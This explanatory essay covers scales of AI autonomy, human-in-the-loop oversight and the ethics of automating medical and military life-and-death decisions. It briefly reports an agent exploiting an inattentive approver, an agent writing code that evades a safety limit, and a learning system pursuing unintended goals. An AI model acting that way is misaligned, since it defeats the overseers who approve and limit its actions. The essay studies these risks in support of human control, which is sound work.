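# Levels of AI autonomy in high-consequence decisions, human control and the centaur model

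## Levels of autonomy, from advice to full automation

An AI system's level of autonomy is how much of a decision it makes and carries out without a person. At the low end, the machine gives advice and a person does the rest. At the high end, full automation, the machine decides and acts, and no person can intervene in the individual case. Partial autonomy covers everything in between. Engineers have debated how much autonomy a machine should have since computers first began to steer equipment. Doctors, soldiers and lawyers now debate it too, because a machine's mistake in their fields can also kill someone.

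In the popular centaur model, a human and a machine reach one decision together. The name comes from chess, where some players competed with a computer's help. Supporters hope that the pair will decide better than either would alone, and that a person who stays involved can catch the machine's errors and answer for the result. Testing this requires more precise terms, because "a human stays in control" can describe both a surgeon who guides every millimetre of a cut and a technician who watches forty screens.

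### High-consequence decisions

A high-consequence decision is one whose errors can cause death, serious injury or other harm that is hard to reverse. The time available also matters, because it determines whether a person can check the machine. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) ranks applications roughly by these criteria. It places film recommendations at the bottom, since a bad one does little harm. Medical, legal and financial systems are in the middle because they can do great damage, but people often have a chance to reconsider a decision or repair the harm. Trading algorithms have caused flash crashes that lost billions of dollars within minutes, yet market managers with good logs could often repair the damage, and a doctor may have time to ask a colleague about a program's recommendation. Life-critical systems such as self-driving cars, pacemakers and implantable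 defibrillators are at the top because they must act fast and their actions may be irreversible.

The more severe the possible harm, the more people want a human to check the decision, but a human can check less when time is short. An airbag has to fire before any driver could approve it, so nobody proposes requiring human approval. A choice of cancer drug can wait for a meeting. The hard cases are decisions that must be made within minutes or hours, because a person has time to review them but the delay can do harm.

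### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the machine decides and acts, and no person can intervene in the individual case.

The most explicit definitions of these phrases come from weapons policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023), a briefing for the US Congress, equates "human in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. That class includes "fire and forget" guided missiles, so a person can be in the loop and still be unable to call the missile back after launch. The phrase refers only to the choice of target, but it is easy to mistake it for a description of the whole process.

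With a human on the loop, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), operators can monitor the weapon and halt an attack. With the human out of the loop, a weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a law article on military AI, defines "out of the loop" more strictly, with humans entirely absent from the process. Hardly any real system meets that definition, since someone switched on the weapon or implanted the pacemaker. It is more useful to ask whether anyone could have stopped a particular shot or dose.

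Official language can also sound stricter than it is. US policy requires human judgment over the use of force, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) points out that this does not mean a human must be in the loop. A commander can exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to send a weapon that then picks its own targets.

Being on the loop can mean having very high responsibility and very little to do, which is how the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the jobs that automation had created over the previous 15 years.

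### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

These three phrases give only a coarse scale. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a finer one, and most later scales were developed from it or in response to it. Their report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied vehicles and mechanical arms that an operator controls from a distance, and how well the work goes as the computer takes over more of it. Its ten levels run from no computer help at all to a machine that ignores the person's input.

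A hypothetical case illustrates the levels. A woman on a hospital ward has a fever, a racing pulse and falling blood pressure. Her doctor suspects sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. She could die if antibiotics are delayed, but the wrong antibiotic could also harm her if she is allergic to it or it does not work on her infection.

| Level | What the computer does | What happens on the ward |
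|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The doctor spots the signs, picks a drug and orders it |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The screen lists every antibiotic the hospital stocks |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows three that suit the likely infection |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen shows one drug and one dose |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The order goes out when the doctor signs |
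| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The order goes out after 15 minutes unless the doctor stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The order goes out at once and the doctor gets a message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The order goes out and the doctor learns of it by looking it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The order goes out and the software messages the doctor in cases it selects |
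| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The order goes out and no doctor sees it |

The steps between levels change different things, so the numbers don't measure a single quantity that rises evenly. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person sees, and levels 7 to 9 differ in what the person finds out afterwards. Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens if the person does nothing. Suppose the doctor is called away to treat a cardiac arrest. At level 5 the patient waiting for her decision goes untreated while she is gone, whereas at level 6 the software sends out an antibiotic that nobody has checked.

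That step also separates a human in the loop from a human on the loop. It is less clear at what level the human is out of the loop. At level 7, the doctor who gets the message might still stop a slow drip, which keeps her on the loop, but she cannot undo an injection. From level 8 up, she has no reliable way to intervene in time.

### Four stages of one decision

An alert fits badly on this scale. A program that reads every patient's vital signs once a minute and flags the worrying ones does work that no ward staff could do by hand. Yet it scores near the bottom because it proposes no treatment and orders nothing. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) instead splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level, anywhere from fully manual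 to fully automatic. Under this model, a designer compares the options mainly by their effects on the person, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill.

The hospital could install its sepsis software in four versions:

- **An alert.** The software gathers the readings and analyses them with no help. Choosing and acting stay with the doctor.
- **A recommended antibiotic.** The software now does much of the choosing too. The doctor can take the suggestion or leave it, and she places the order herself.
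- **An order that goes out unless a doctor stops it.** The software carries out its choice, and the doctor holds a veto for 15 minutes.
- **An order nobody sees.** All four stages are automatic.

Rating each stage of a decision separately shows that a person's control over the late stages is only as good as the machine's work in the early ones. A single rating for the whole decision hides this. If the software failed to retrieve an old allergy note from the record, the doctor who approves the drug does so without that note. She is in the loop when the drug is chosen but not when the information is gathered, and her approval looks the same on paper whether or not the note was retrieved.

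Even software that only gives advice, the mildest form of automation, can make a fully automated decision about whom to give advice on. When software alerts doctors to patients who may need attention, the doctor decides what to do about the patients it flags but gets no prompt to look at the others. Unless somebody spots the signs unaided, the software has in effect decided alone that those patients can wait.

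### The driving levels

The best-known scale today is for cars. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineers' association SAE International, has six levels. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving. At Level 1 the car handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while the driver watches the road and supervises. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving while it is switched on. A Level 3 user may stop supervising but must take over when alerted. A Level 4 system doesn't need the user to take over because it can bring the car to a safe stop by itself, but it works only within set limits, such as certain roads, speeds or weather. A Level 5 system works without such limits.

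The manufacturer assigns the level of driving automation. SAE International holds that no practical test could establish it, because the level expresses what the designer intended the human and the system to do. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep at the wheel therefore still counts as the person ready to take over. This approach is reasonable for defining terms but less useful for judging whether a car is safe, because the level describes only what the person is supposed to do.

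The scale covers sustained driving, so it excludes automatic emergency braking, which acts only for a moment. A Level 0 car can therefore have a system that makes a life-or-death decision without human approval. Systems at Levels 1 to 3 switch off immediately when the driver asks, but those at Levels 4 and 5 may delay, which limits the driver's control.

### Surgical robots and billing codes

Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots, which, unlike cars, had no agreed levels. A Level 0 robot reproduces the surgeon's own movements. A Level 1 robot gives mechanical guidance, for instance by keeping an instrument inside a permitted area, while the surgeon keeps continuous control. At Level 2 the surgeon controls the robot in discrete steps, for example by marking where a row of stitches should go and then watching the robot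 sew them. At Level 3 the robot works out possible strategies and the surgeon selects or approves one. At Level 4 the robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision, much as a trainee surgeon does. A Level 5 robot performs whole operations alone, which Yang and colleagues called science fiction at the time.

In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) applied a version of this scale to robots cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and found none above Level 3. The robots at Level 3 include one that mills bone in hip and knee surgery and one that harvests hair follicles for transplants, although errors in these procedures have very different consequences. Lee and colleagues note that risk depends on the procedure, so levels of autonomy cannot be used as a classification of risk. Their scale also conflicts with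 the FDA's terminology. Since 2015 the agency has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", to stress that the machines it clears have no autonomy.

US medical billing uses yet another scheme. Doctors report their services with CPT codes, which the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains, and *CPT Appendix S* classifies software by its output. Assistive software presents clinically relevant data and leaves the interpretation to the doctor. Augmentative software derives new information from the data, such as a risk score, but draws no conclusion. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion without a doctor's involvement.

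The autonomous class has three levels, which closely fit the sepsis ward. At Level I the software recommends an action and a physician must implement or reject it, as with the suggested antibiotic. At Level II the software acts unless a physician cancels, and the physician gets a reasonable opportunity to do so beforehand, as with the 15-minute veto. At Level III the software starts treatment by itself and continues unless a physician chooses to intervene. The order that nobody sees has no class, because even Level III requires a physician's oversight and review. That requirement seems to be recent. The earlier definition of Level III, in the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, mentioned only that the physician had to take the initiative to contest the machine's action.

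The AMA's panel accepted the new wording in May 2026. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, applicants and reviewers had trouble telling the categories apart, especially assistive and augmentative. The distinction affects real products. The code set had one AI code when the taxonomy was introduced in 2021, and the panel has now accepted 43.

The meaning of "autonomous" varies by field. For billing, a program can count as autonomous at Level I without having the power to give a patient anything. The Pentagon would call a weapon semi-autonomous if it waits for an operator to choose the target. SAE International avoids the word because people use it for too many things and because even the most advanced driving system obeys its users' commands. It also strongly discourages loose use of "control." A headline about autonomous medical AI could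 refer to software anywhere from level 4 to about level 7 on the 1978 scale.

### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

The newest of these scales covers AI agents, programs built on AI models that can browse the web, run code and otherwise act on a computer. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. Its running example is a request for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy.

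As an operator, the user plans the research, and the agent helps when asked. A collaborator splits the work with the agent and can take over any part of it at any time. A consultant gives feedback on the agent's plan and results but cannot take over the work. The agent contacts an approver only when it gets stuck, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

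Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from ability. A very capable agent can run at the lowest level if its developer makes it consult the user before every step, and a weak one can run alone on a simple, well-defined task. They recommend the operator role for high-stakes work that demands expertise, and the approver role for work with many small, low-stakes decisions. They warn that a bored approver may accept every request without reading it, and that an agent whose goals differ from the user's could exploit this to win approval for risky actions.

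The paper's claim that autonomy and ability are separate is less convincing given how it proposes to measure autonomy. An agent would attempt a set of tasks with no help, then with more and more human involvement until it passed some threshold, and its level would depend on how much help it needed. An agent that failed alone would get a lower level because it is weak, whatever its designer intended. SAE International avoids this problem by not measuring levels at all, but it then has to take the manufacturer's word.

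In this framework, too, the user can be another AI, so an agent whose "approver" is a second program would count as Level 4 with no human involved. The absence of a human is a large gap in a high-consequence decision, and readers could not tell from the level number alone that it exists.

Sorted by what a person must or may do, the five scales line up roughly as follows.

| Arrangement | Sheridan and Verplank | Driving, SAE International | Surgery, Yang and colleagues | Billing, AMA | AI agents, Feng and colleagues |
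|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person decides, with or without help | 1–4 | 0–1 | 0–1 | Assistive, augmentative | Operator |
| Nothing happens until a person approves | 5 | None | 3 | Autonomous I | Operator, for steps the agent proposes |
| The machine acts, and a person can step in | 6 | 2 | 2 and 4 | Autonomous II and III | Collaborator, consultant |
| The machine acts, and calls a person when it needs one | None | 3 | None | None | Approver |
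| The machine acts without relying on a person | 7–10 | 4–5 | 5 | None | Observer |

Some of these placements are debatable. An observer can still switch the system off, and a passenger in a Level 5 car can still request a stop. The fourth row fits the 1978 scale poorly, because that scale has no level for a machine that handles the ordinary cases and passes on the rest, as a Level 3 car does. Medicine has a similar arrangement called delegation by case, in which a fixed rule determines which patients the machine decides on alone and which go to a doctor. Such a system has no single level, because it leaves the doctor out of the loop for some patients and only advises the doctor on others.

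### Whether more automation means less control

Shneiderman thinks each of these scales is wrong to put human control and automation on a single line. With full human control at one end and full automation at the other, any increase in automation must reduce human control. He traces that assumption to the 1978 scale and criticizes its repetition in the driving levels. He proposes a chart with separate axes for automation and human control, so that a designer can aim for high levels of both.

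Much of his case rests on examples. Surgical robots are heavily automated and give surgeons finer control of incisions than they would have with unaided hands. Elevators and modern cameras are also heavily automated, but their users still feel that they are operating the device. Other corners of the chart have legitimate uses too. Airbags and pacemakers combine high automation with low control because there is no time for a person to act. Playing the piano combines low automation with high control because people do it for the sake of playing. He warns against both excessive automation, with the Boeing 737 MAX as his example, and excessive human control, for which his remedies include ignition locks that stop drunk people from starting their cars.

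The sepsis ward could follow his advice by using software that drafts the order, shows the readings behind it and any allergy on record, lets the doctors set how readily it raises an alarm, and logs every order for later review. This would automate more of the work than a bare "approve" button does, while also giving the doctors more control.

Part of the disagreement, though, is about what "automation" means. Shneiderman uses the word for how much a machine does, while Sheridan and Verplank were mostly grading who makes the final decision. He puts the land mine next to the mousetrap, low in both automation and human control, because it is a simple device. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a buried mine would be close to level 10, since it acts regardless of what anyone decides. For the final decision, there is a real trade-off between automation and human control. The antibiotic either waits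 for the doctor's signature or it doesn't, and no screen design gives her both the check and the speed. But Shneiderman is right that a single number misses most of what matters over the whole working life of a system, with its settings, displays and logs.

People who use levels have several answers to their critics. Parasuraman and colleagues offered their four-stage model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, which is hard to reconcile with Shneiderman's complaint that even this model treats full automation as the goal. SAE International states that its levels are not a ranking and that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car that drives in mixed traffic and bad weather is harder to build. SAE International does accept part of the objection. For simplicity, its standard combines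 the human's role with the conditions in which a system works, although these are separate dimensions, so an accurate description needs both the level and the conditions.

Another argument for a scale of autonomy is that its intermediate levels offer an alternative to all-or-nothing automation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) observes that designers had traditionally given each task either to the human or to the machine. Intermediate levels were attractive because they might keep operators involved and aware of what was going on.

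A tougher criticism is that knowing an arrangement is "level 6" may not let us predict how people will behave in it. In an exchange with the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that existing models of levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions fail to match what happens in real life. Both sides wanted research to move from constrained, artificial tasks into real working environments. Until it does, a hospital can use the levels to specify what its sepsis software may do, but not to forecast how often a doctor with 15 minutes and a full ward will read the order.

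## Moral and safety arguments over automating life-and-death decisions

People disagree about how much autonomy hospitals and armies should give machines in life-and-death decisions. Supporters of automation point to the deaths that human error causes. Opponents fear that machines will make worse errors, or think that people should make some decisions no matter how well a machine would make them. Many of the most detailed arguments are about weapons, and some apply to hospitals better than others.

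### Fewer fatal errors

According to the lives-saved argument, when a mistake can kill, the decision should go to whoever makes the fewest fatal mistakes. For some decisions that is a machine, so insisting on a person means more people die.

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin applies this to war. A roboticist who has worked on software to keep armed robots within the laws of war, he expects such robots to behave better than soldiers, though never perfectly. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It does not panic, tire of fighting or want revenge for a dead friend. It can combine reports from more sensors than a person could follow. It also need not distort new information to fit prior expectations, a human habit that may have contributed to the US Navy's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988.

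Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq for the human side of the comparison. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, which included needlessly damaging property and hitting or kicking people. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect. Respondents with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreatment.

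These figures leave plenty of room for improvement, but they cover attitudes and admitted misconduct, so they don't give a rate of wrongful killing to compare with a robot's. There was also no robot to compare, since the only system presented in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* is a prototype that Arkin's laboratory had tested in simulation. Arkin expects robots to outperform soldiers in narrow kinds of situation, "not soon and not easily", and he supports a moratorium until they can meet international standards. If they ever do outperform soldiers, he thinks there may be a moral duty to use them. He compares this to campaigners' argument that armies have a duty to use precision-guided bombs in cities.

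One reply is that robot armies could reduce deaths per battle but still increase total deaths by making war more common. In his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* to the UN Human Rights Council, Heyns (2013) warns that a government that risks none of its own soldiers will find it easier to go to war. This is a serious objection to robot armies, but it has little force in hospitals, because a better sepsis program does not increase the number of sepsis cases.

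A reply that does apply to hospitals is that the argument compares a machine alone with a person alone. A doctor who reviews the machine's suggestions might make fewer fatal mistakes than either, so insisting on a person would save lives even though the machine is better than the doctor. But she might instead overrule good suggestions and delay urgent ones, and moral reasoning can't determine which of these happens.

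### Decisions that come too fast, and patients with no doctor

Some decisions leave less time than a person needs to make them, so if they must be made, a machine has to make them. Sparrow (2007) accepts much of this argument in *Killer Robots*, even though he opposes autonomous weapons. He predicts that air combat will become too fast for human pilots, and that enemies will attack the radio links people use to supervise robots. Once one country can field weapons that work without supervision, he expects every other country to have a strong reason to do the same.

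Even when a weapon must fire too quickly for a person to approve each shot, people can still decide beforehand where it may operate, for how long and against what. Some of the need for speed also comes from military competition, because one side needs a fast weapon when the other has one. A treaty could ease that pressure. A pacemaker must act quickly for medical reasons that no treaty could change, though sepsis care usually leaves time for some human review.

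A shortage of experts is a better argument for automation in medicine. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias describes a program that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images, meant for places with no experienced pathologist, such as poor rural areas. Requiring an expert to confirm every diagnosis would defeat the purpose, because a place that had the expert wouldn't need the program. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and took less care over false alarms, which can still do a healthy person great financial and emotional harm.

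The program only has to be better than no diagnosis, or a very late one. That standard is easy to meet, but the argument gives a hospital with pathologists no reason to remove them. Even a remote clinic need not automate every diagnosis. It could delegate by case, with the program reporting clear results itself and sending doubtful images to a specialist elsewhere.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap occurs when nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm because a machine made the decision. Matthias set out the problem in 2004. It is fair to blame a person for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. An ordinary machine's operating manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who chooses to use it accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is to blame. For example, if a properly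 made candle burns down a house, whoever lit it is at fault, but if a candle explodes, its maker is.

A learning machine does not fit this division because it keeps changing after it leaves the factory. No manual can list what it will do, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer has enough control to deserve the blame. A machine that learns by trial and error also has to make errors to improve, so an error doesn't necessarily mean that anyone built it badly. Matthias thinks it unrealistic to give up such machines and concludes that society has to face the gap. His argument applies less well to software that stops learning before its release, since the maker can test the finished version. But testing a neural network shows only how it behaves on the cases tried, and the next patient may differ from all of them.

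Sparrow argues for prohibiting autonomous weapons because it is hard to assign responsibility for what they do. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but it is unclear who should face one when the aircraft made the decision.

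The programmers may have warned the army about the aircraft's limits, and the more it learns for itself, the less they could have predicted what it would do. Sparrow thinks blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander sent the aircraft out but did not choose its target. Trying the aircraft makes no sense, because punishment requires real suffering and we could not recognize any in a machine. Yet he holds that a just war requires somebody to answer for each death, as the least respect owed to an enemy, so it is wrong to use the weapon if nobody can. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commander's control but too immature to bear the blame.

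His conclusion depends on how independent the machine is. The aircraft in his example acts for its own reasons, and he allows that it might want revenge for other robots. For less independent weapons, he accepts the rule that applies to artillery, where whoever orders the firing knows that some shells will land off target and is responsible for them.

Sepsis software seems much more like artillery. Suppose a hospital installs a program knowing that it misses 3 of every 100 sepsis cases. Whoever chose the program, its settings and the wards that would use it can answer for those choices, even though nobody chose which patients it would miss. This holds provided that the error rate was known and the program performs as tested.

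Other writers try to fill the gap by arranging responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check", in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility for whatever the robots do. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, thinks the military chain of command can solve the problem. Heyns suggests recording every lethal operation and reviewing the footage afterwards, or dividing responsibility among those involved. He also sees a difficulty with relying on commanders, because the law normally holds them responsible for a subordinate's crime only if they knew or should have known about it, and he doubts they will understand the programming well enough for that test to be met.

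A blank check settles whom to put on trial, but it is less clear that it makes the punishment fair. People can volunteer to pay for damage they did not cause, as insurers do, but volunteering does not make anyone guilty of something they couldn't foresee or prevent. How much this matters depends on what the victims need. Matthias points out that society already shares the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, through taxes and insurance. That could be enough for a patient who needs money for further treatment, but not for the families of the bombed soldiers, who want to know who killed them and why.

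### Dignity

Some opponents would object to machines deciding to kill even if a person could be held accountable for every death. Heyns argues that nobody should hand such a decision to a machine, because it requires a human being to deliberate and to reckon with the life lost. In his view a machine can do neither, since it has no morality and cannot die. For Heyns, this consideration overrides all others and would hold even if autonomous weapons obeyed the laws of war and saved lives on average. It applies to killing enemy fighters as well as civilians. Human Rights Watch also makes this argument, objecting that these weapons would kill without the human capacity to understand the value of a life.

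The best reply compares autonomous weapons with the weapons that armies already use. An artillery crew that fires at a map reference does not know who is there or deliberate about each person. If that is permissible, using a robot cannot be wrong just because it does not deliberate about each victim. Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, defends the view that autonomous weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity. A response in the same journal, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that the supposed moral difference between these weapons and accepted ones is illusory. Sparrow concedes that the case for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have often claimed, but he still thinks it is strong enough to justify a ban.

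Heyns's position has some merit. Someone in an artillery crew could refuse to fire. Heyns also counts the objection to machines with power over life and death among the reasons for the ban on landmines. He worries, too, about losing soldiers who do better than the law requires, since a robot built to meet the minimum standard would never show mercy beyond it.

Heyns sets surgical and rescue robots apart because they do not decide to kill anyone. But he also describes an assumption behind most legal and moral codes that humans should make the decisions that take a life or have other grave consequences. That assumption could apply to a program that assigns the last intensive care bed and turns away a man who then dies. He might reasonably have wanted to plead his case to someone who knows what dying means.

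The woman with sepsis differs from an enemy soldier because everyone involved wants her to live, and she or her family can agree beforehand to let the machine decide. If she prefers the more accurate machine, it is hard to see how refusing it to her protects her dignity. The dignity argument is much stronger against a machine that refuses treatment than against one that gives treatment the patient wants.

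### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that human control need not end when the machine decides, although the responsibility and dignity arguments both tend to assume that it does. The paper starts from a theory of free will in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. It then treats the machine as part of that process and derives two conditions for meaningful human control.

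One condition, called tracking, is that the system must respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people, usually those who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is what the system would have done if the facts had been different. An image program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

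Sepsis software could fail in the same way. Suppose night staff order a certain blood test only when a patient worries them. A program trained on the hospital's records might learn that a test at 3 a.m. is a sign of sepsis. It would do well on past cases, but it would not alert the doctor of a woman with the same infection who was tested at noon, because it had learned to detect the staff's worry rather than the illness.

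Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly blame her for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail when programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. On the ward, an engineer might know that the software often misses patients on beta blockers, drugs that slow the pulse, and assume that the doctors will catch them. The doctor knows that she must answer for her patients, but hasn't been told that the software often misses those on beta blockers.

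Under these conditions, someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but has little control. A future weapon might meet both conditions without anyone approving each attack, given better technology, well-trained commanders and strict limits on its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judged that the weapons of 2018 would not meet them if they chose their own targets in an unpredictable setting. Control can also depend on the surroundings, so a car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control on a road that keeps cyclists in a separate lane.

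Meaningful human control does not guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack controls the weapon and is guilty. A harder problem is deciding whose reasons the system should respond to. A hospital manager may want fewer false alarms while a doctor wants no missed cases, and a program cannot fully satisfy both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may disagree about which reasons matter and how reliably a system must respond to them, so two hospitals could apply the same definition to the same software and disagree about whether it is under meaningful human control.

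### The overseer who takes the blame

A hospital or an army could try to close the responsibility gap by requiring a named overseer's signature. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains why this can go wrong. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology.

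One of Elish's cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where operators shut off cooling pumps because the control room misled them about the water level, and the press blamed human error. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that blame did not reach the designers, managers and regulators who had determined what the operators could see and do. She chose famous accidents and studied the press coverage, so her cases show that this happens but not how often.

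Having the power to make a decision may not be enough to make a person responsible for it. Sparrow considers a fighter pilot whose computer marks each aircraft on the display as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but if the label is wrong, it is doubtful that the pilot is to blame. This gap between the power to decide and responsibility may grow with the number of cases. According to Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, people are now expected to supervise systems whose pace and scale far exceed human abilities.

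The doctor who has 15 minutes to veto an antibiotic can fairly answer for the order if the screen shows her the readings and the allergy note, she knows about the beta blockers, and she has time to look. In that case, her signature closes the responsibility gap. If she has forty orders waiting and sees only the name of a drug, her signature does little more than give later investigators somebody to name. That may be worse than leaving the gap open, because investigators can stop at her and never reach the people who chose the settings or decided how many doctors would be on duty. Without a signature, they would at least have to ask who was responsible.

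### Repeated and unforeseen errors

An overseer who can't fairly take the blame might still be worth having if she can stop the machine. The safety argument for keeping her is that programs can fail in ways that testing may not reveal. A single program may make the same error at hundreds of sites, and a learned program may optimize for something its makers never intended. Somebody therefore needs the power to step in before the harm spreads.

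A doctor who forgets that beta blockers hide a racing pulse puts her own patients at risk until a colleague notices, but a program with the same blind spot running in 500 hospitals puts patients in all of them at risk at once. The program may still make fewer errors than doctors on average. But doctors differ, and a disagreement between two of them is a warning, whereas a second copy of the program will make the same mistake as the first. However, the program's makers can correct all 500 copies with one update, which nobody can do with 500 doctors.

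As an example of an unintended aim, Matthias imagines a robot pet that adjusts its own walk. It learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a small child. Nobody told it to gallop, but galloping served a goal its designers had given it.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, make the broadest version of the argument. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance, and they hold that the risk to people rises as users give up control. In a task with many steps, an early error can carry through to every later step, and actions that seem safe one at a time can be harmful together. An agent that writes new code might also create a process that gets around a safety limit. They consider this a severe risk if the limit protects lives, as it would for an autonomous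 surgeon or a missile system. They recommend stopping short of full autonomy and always keeping some human control.

Mitchell and colleagues reached this view by considering how more autonomy would affect each of fourteen values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Drawing on research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports, they give reasons to expect various dangers but do not measure how often these dangers occur. They find no clear benefit in full autonomy, which is hard to reconcile with their view that autonomy can bring more help and, if the system is accurate, more efficiency. Some advocates of full autonomy hope that strong AI would offset human error and irrationality. Mitchell and colleagues answer that even an AI with general, human-like abilities should remain under some human control.

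A program that reads medical scans and sends out results with no doctor involved leaves the human out of the loop, but it is not "fully autonomous" by their definition because it does not write its own code. Their argument counts much more against open-ended agents than against a narrow diagnostic program.

Mitchell and colleagues also give an example of people stopping an error. In 1980, US warning computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before staff compared different warning systems and found that the alarm was false. The staff had other evidence and enough time to check it. A program might have made the same comparison, so the example is a better argument for independent evidence and a delay than for human judgment itself.

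The power to intervene doesn't always help. At Three Mile Island, operators switched off pumps that the safety system had started. Heyns adds that a supervisor may have no real power if the machine acts within nanoseconds on information she can't access. For software used in 500 hospitals, the most useful person may be someone who monitors the results from all of them and can switch the program off everywhere, without approving individual orders.

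### What greater accuracy would change

Some of these objections would disappear if machines became accurate enough. In 2013, Heyns doubted that robots could recognize a wounded or surrendering soldier, or weigh the likely harm to civilians against the military value of a target. If machines could do both more reliably than soldiers, his objection would no longer apply.

The safety argument becomes weaker but still holds. A program that is very accurate on average can still fail badly on one rare kind of patient, or on every patient after a faulty update. High accuracy may even make such failures harder to catch because, as Mitchell and colleagues observe, people are more likely to trust a system wrongly if it is right most of the time. High accuracy could also make the moral crumple zone worse, since the doctor still signs the orders but has less and less reason to read them.

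Greater accuracy does not close the responsibility gap either, though it reduces the number of deaths for which no one can be held responsible. The dignity argument does not depend on accuracy at all. Two of the arguments for automation do not require the machine to be better than an expert, because when there is no time or no doctor, it only has to be better than doing nothing.

Anyone who relies on the arguments that survive may have to accept more deaths. Suppose that errors kill 10 in every 100,000 patients when a program decides alone, 15 when doctors decide alone, and 12 when doctors review the program's decisions. Keeping the doctors then means two more deaths per 100,000 patients than using the program alone. Heyns would accept the extra deaths when the decision is one to kill. In medicine, the extra deaths would be among the patients, and many of them might prefer the program. But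 if only 8 die when doctors review the program's decisions, the lives-saved argument also supports keeping the doctors.

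## The arithmetic of human review

Doctors who review a program's decisions may save lives or cause deaths, depending on how many of the program's errors they correct and how many of its correct decisions they replace with wrong ones. A hospital that knows both numbers can calculate the result with simple algebra. Without them, it has no good reason to assume that review makes patients safer.

### When a reviewer helps

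Suppose a machine gets a share e of its cases wrong. A reviewer looks at every case, corrects a share c of the machine's errors and wrongly overturns a share f of its correct outputs. The errors she lets through make up e(1 − c) of all cases, and the errors she introduces make up (1 − e)f. The final error rate is therefore

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Suppose an AI system decides wrongly in a fraction e of cases, and a human reviewer corrects a fraction c of those errors but changes a fraction f of the correct decisions to wrong ones. Review lowers the error rate only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f, that is, if she removes more errors than she adds.

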